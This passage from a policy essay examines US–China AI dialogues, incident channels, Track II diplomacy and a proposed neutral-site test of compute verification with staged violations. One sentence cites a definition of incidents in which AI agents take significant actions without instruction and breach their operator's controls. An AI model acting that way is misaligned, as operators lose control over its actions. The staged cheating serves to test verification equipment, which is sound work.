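| Washington, September | The two countries "established" an SI Dialogue, with the next exchange "by" November, and agreed on a channel for SI incidents | The two sides agreed "on the establishment of" an AI Dialogue, with the next exchange "in" November, and on a channel for AI incidents |
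| Shenzhen, November | No written summary in the first days; spoken accounts of human control over military AI and of "joint guardrails" | More cooperation on AI, which should remain under human control |

The White House's text on the May summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention the AI dialogue. The Chinese foreign ministry announced it a few days after the summit, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House may have left it out because the idea was still unsettled in Washington. Just before the summit, a senior American official said that nobody had yet decided what form a communication channel would take.

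The September texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, are much closer to each other, although the White House said that both leaders had agreed to the term "super intelligence". In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that neither side had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the notifications would contain.

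Treasury Secretary Bessent had proposed the channel to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that week. On the day of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes this contrast between the president's posts and his officials' diplomacy.

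VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing people interviewed by Reuters, reports that by mid-November the incident channel was not yet working and senior officials were contacting one another directly instead. Bessent expected more from Shenzhen, and the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he planned to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That would have been the first official subject close to verification, though testing one's own model is different from letting a rival confirm the test.

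After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. According to Xinhua's account, which appears in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That wording covers far more than military decisions but sets no limit on any of them. TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

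Trump's remark about "joint guardrails", which KJZZ reported, came the next day. As of 4 December 2026, neither government appears to have published anything more specific. None of these texts provides for verifying compute or anything else about AI.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested a different order to the UN Security Council in September. He wanted governments to begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems for verifying each other's commitments, and finally create a global alert system. The United States and China have understandably begun with the alerts, since a warning channel doesn't require either country to let inspectors into its facilities.

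### How unofficial work reaches officials

Briefings are the simplest route, since busy officials can use a short summary of a long discussion they didn't attend. Organisers may easily find occasions to give them. Bessent announced his plans for Shenzhen in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which also runs the Track II dialogue on the digital economy. The speech shows that the organisers can bring in a cabinet member as a speaker, but it isn't evidence that he reads their papers.

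Timing probably matters as much as access. Hass says that when two presidents announce a dialogue and know they will meet again in four months, they create an expectation of progress by that meeting. Their staffs then need something to announce. AsiaOne reports that the next Trump–Xi meeting is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A two-page proposal for a joint technical test could be useful to officials in the weeks before such a meeting, but they would probably not read it in the weeks after.

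Participants can also bring ideas into government by taking jobs there. If Cole joins the Commerce Department, he will know which checks Chen thought an operator could evade. Most of the known moves between government and the Brookings dialogue have been in the other direction, with people joining the dialogue after leaving office. Former officials help a group write proposals in a form that a ministry can use, but they cannot approve them.

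A shared draft gives officials wording that people from both countries have already accepted. In the digital-economy dialogue's agreement, published by the National Committee on US–China Relations (NCUSCR, 2025), both delegations judged that full decoupling would be "unbearable". An American official who wants to use that language knows that at least some well-connected Chinese readers have no objection to it. For verification, a useful draft would define training or list what inspectors may carry into a building.

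If both sides have tested the equipment, an official who distrusts Cole and Chen can also ask other engineers to repeat the test. The official nuclear experiment of 1988 served this purpose by letting each government examine measurements its own specialists had made.

### Did Track II produce the 2024 understanding?

The understanding on nuclear weapons is the best available test of whether these routes work, because the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed on much the same principle by early 2024. The teams included people with access to both governments. The Geneva talks had just failed, so officials who wanted something for the presidents to announce may have welcomed a point that experts from both countries already accepted.

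However, the Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, so the 2024 Track II agreement cannot have been the source of the American position. It could still have helped persuade Beijing, or shown Washington that Beijing was ready to agree.

Evidence that unofficial talks shaped the 2024 understanding is hard to find. Sullivan describes it as "a breaking of the seal" for cooperation on AI, but his account to the Los Angeles Times does not mention unofficial talks. Edelman does not cite it as a success when he defends Track II in the Brookings podcast, which is slightly surprising if the participants knew that their work had shaped it. But anyone who values deniability has a reason not to claim credit, and Chinese participants may not be free to describe what they told their ministries.

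Track II may have made the agreement somewhat easier to reach, but nobody has shown that it did. Better evidence would be an account from a Chinese official, or an unusual phrase that appeared first in a Track II draft and later in the official text.

Even if unofficial talks were shown to have influenced the nuclear promise, we would learn little from that about compute. Both governments could make the promise without changing what they were doing, without letting in an inspector and without asking a company for access. Under a proposal to verify a training run, they would have to do all three.

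### What could go wrong in the handover

The first problem for an unofficial group is finding officials to hand its work to. In 2024 the State Department and the National Security Council led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. In 2026 the main contacts were the Treasury secretary and a vice premier responsible for the economy. A group that had spent 2024 briefing the Geneva delegations would have had to start again with different officials. The Treasury also helped to write the November rule on remote access to chips, so the department that talks to China about AI safety is also restricting China's computing power.

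Responsibilities within each country are just as scattered. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, lists the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries and the planning commission among the Chinese agencies that oversee AI, with no central body for AI safety. In Washington, Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is working out how the government should receive incident reports, but it is not a regulator.

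*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which grew out of a 1987 US–Soviet agreement and keep a communication line open day and night. They offer a working model for an official body responsible for AI verification. An AI equivalent could receive declarations and test results as well as warnings. It would need staff who understand them, and both governments are short of such people. Paul Triolo told VOA that even an incident channel would probably need dedicated technical staff.

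The main American agency for testing AI models, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has an annual budget of $15 million, according to Delo. Britain's equivalent has almost $90 million. At Cankaya's most optimistic price, installing monitoring equipment at five sites with 10,000 H100s each would use the American agency's entire annual budget. In China, many of the best technical experts work at research institutes that have no power to demand access to a company's models.

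Private ownership adds a step that the nuclear negotiators did not face. Triolo points out that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could agree on when to tell each other. No US federal law requires developers to make such reports. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no deadline for reporting and does not require them to inform a regulator. The same gap would affect a declaration of compute, because the US government cannot reliably declare how many chips an American company used for training if the company does not have to report it.

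Security rules could separate the people who did the unofficial work from the people who continue it. Cole might need a security clearance before he could advise an American delegation, and investigators would ask about his contacts with Chen. If officials classified the test results, Chen could no longer discuss an experiment he had helped design. The two engineers can reduce this risk by publishing their methods before either government takes over, so that later classified work would still start from a version both sides could read.

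Leaks could also hurt the companies. If a company opened a data hall to inspectors and a newspaper then reported its cooling problems, the company would not open another. Triolo thinks the incident channel will last only if the governments can protect sensitive information. Leaks about the equipment itself would matter less if the two sides had already agreed to publish its failures.

Sullivan's advice lapsed when an election changed the administration, and the next handover could have the same effect. An economist told CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump already has less room to deliver on promises because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Some Democrats want more restraint on AI than he does. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development, and if Congress took up her idea, it would soon want to know whether China was pausing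 too.

### A possible sequence

A group that started now would have about two years before the next American president took office. The sequence below, including its test design, is an illustration that no government or dialogue has adopted. It begins with the people who can act most freely and brings in governments as the work becomes harder to do without them.

The sequence starts with narrow technical problems, as MacCarthy and Schonander's approach does. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* compares more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries and suggests which topics suit official or unofficial talks. It sets aside subjects linked to existing tensions. These would probably include compute verification because of export controls, so unofficial participants have a reason to discuss it before officials do.

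Cole, Chen and about ten colleagues spend three months on some 20 bilingual terms for one experiment. They can reuse existing definitions of training and FLOP, but they must also define a violation, a mismatch and an incident. American agencies supplied one useful starting point in October 2026 when they defined an "SI control incident". As the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, this is an incident in which AI agents take significant actions without instruction, breaching their operator's controls.

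That definition would not cover a company that secretly trained a forbidden model, because its own staff would have given the instructions. A channel for such incidents would be the wrong place to report a broken compute limit unless the governments widened its remit. The Chinese translation of "incident" also matters, because 事故 means an accident, while 事件 can also refer to deliberate acts, so a channel for 事故 might exclude deliberate attacks.

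The group then invites Reed and Liu, in a private capacity, to a two-day tabletop exercise. On the first morning, monitoring equipment at an imaginary data centre near Shanghai reports 40 mismatches, all from the same six servers. The operator blames a software update. The American players ask to open the servers, and the company refuses because they hold a hospital's data. That afternoon a newspaper finds out.

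The American players have to decide whether to call the Treasury, the Commerce Department or the State Department. The Chinese players have to work out whether their foreign ministry can order the company to open a server or must ask the industry ministry. The organisers write down every decision where nobody at the table knows who has authority. On the second day the mismatches occur in Virginia, and the two sides swap problems. The exercise uses no chips, so export law is a much smaller obstacle. Its main product is a list of questions for Reed and Liu to take home.

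### The neutral-site test

**A test in a third country.** For the experiment, the group rents one server with eight H200s in Singapore and loads a model that anyone can download. One team operates the server and the other tries to verify this claim:

> During this two-hour session, these eight chips ran only inference, and only on the published model.

Today's equipment could support a small test, but not one covering a whole data centre. If each chip processes 2,000 tokens a second and a token takes about four bytes, the server's text comes to roughly 0.5 megabits a second. The simulated gateway that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues described could handle 39 megabits a second. Because the gateway does not monitor work that stays inside the server, the verifying team would also add a power meter and repeat a sample of the answers on its own computer.

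A referee from a third country decides which sessions contain a violation. In those sessions, the operating team secretly uses at least a tenth of the server's computing time to train or run a different model. In the other sessions, it honestly serves invented customers. The verifying team does not know the order or exact number of each kind of session, and does not learn its results until the end. After every session it must answer "violation" or "no violation", and the referee counts a refusal to choose as an error.

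Before the first session, both teams agree on the errors they will accept. Suppose they want evidence, at 95 per cent confidence, that the equipment misses no more than 5 per cent of violations. They might be tempted to stop after 20 violations if the verifying team had caught them all. But the formula for sampling chips, rearranged, gives the highest miss rate m that is still compatible with catching all n violations, at 95 per cent confidence:

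m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 20, this gives an upper limit of about 14 per cent. Equipment that missed one violation in seven would still have about a 5 per cent chance of detecting all 20. With 59 violations and no misses, the upper limit falls to just under 5 per cent. Lowering it to 1 per cent would take 299 violations with no misses.

The honest sessions count separately because they can only reveal false alarms. Another 59 honest sessions without a false alarm would put the same 5 per cent limit on the false-alarm rate. Even a 5 per cent rate might be too high for regular use. If inspectors ran one session a month at each of 20 compliant sites, it would produce 12 false alarms a year.

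The minimum is then 118 sessions. The teams should run the whole series twice, swapping roles after the first run, so that each side learns how well its own engineers can catch the other's. At four sessions a day, the 236 sessions would take about 12 weeks. The 3,776 chip-hours they use would cost about $15,000 at an assumed $4 each, far less than salaries, flights and lawyers.

If the verifying team misses one violation out of 59, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to about 8 per cent and the equipment fails the agreed standard. The teams can't add sessions until the figures look better, because that would give a poor method several chances to pass. They could decide at the outset to allow one miss, but they would need 93 violations to support the same 5 per cent limit.

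A perfect score also applies only to the kinds of cheating that the operating team tried. Suppose it used ten methods about six times each. Detecting one method six times out of six is compatible with a miss rate of up to 39 per cent, and a real violator would choose the method that worked best. The operating team should therefore spend some weeks looking for its most effective method before the scored sessions begin, and use it in all 59. A prize for every missed violation would help to ensure that its members tried hard to cheat.

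The teams publish the rules before they start and every verdict when they finish, including the misses. Without this commitment, each side could announce only the sessions that suited its government. If a miss exposes a flaw in a commercial chip, the teams tell the manufacturer first and publish the details 90 days later.

### From demonstrations to a text

**Reciprocal demonstrations.** A successful test in Singapore would not show that the equipment worked in a real data centre or on Chinese chips. Each government could next offer one hall of about 1,000 chips that is not used for military work. An American company might volunteer a hall of Nvidia chips, and a Chinese company might volunteer a hall of Huawei chips.

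Governments have to take charge at this stage. They would issue the visas and export licences, tell companies what protection they would get, and give inspectors legal permission to handle data. They should settle these matters for both visits before either begins, because a reciprocal project can easily become one-sided, as happened in 1986 when the State Department refused to let Soviet seismologists into Nevada. The two visits could also take place in the same month, so that neither country had to go first and trust the other to reciprocate.

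The first demonstration should again include staged violations, because touring a compliant data centre would not show visitors whether they could detect cheating by their hosts.

Officials negotiating a text would then have definitions, a list of unanswered questions about authority, and measured error rates. They could start with an agreement to repeat the demonstrations every year and exchange the results, without limiting anyone's compute. This would not require an arms-control treaty for AI, which Kyle Chan of Brookings considers very unlikely in the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

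The main text could be short. It would name one office in each country to receive declarations and complaints, set deadlines for answering a complaint (perhaps 10 days for a written explanation and 30 for a visit), and bar both sides from using verification results in export-control cases. Technical annexes would contain the definitions, equipment designs and permitted errors, and a joint committee of engineers could revise them each year. If the negotiators put a FLOP figure or a chip type in the main text, they might have to reopen the whole agreement whenever the hardware changed.
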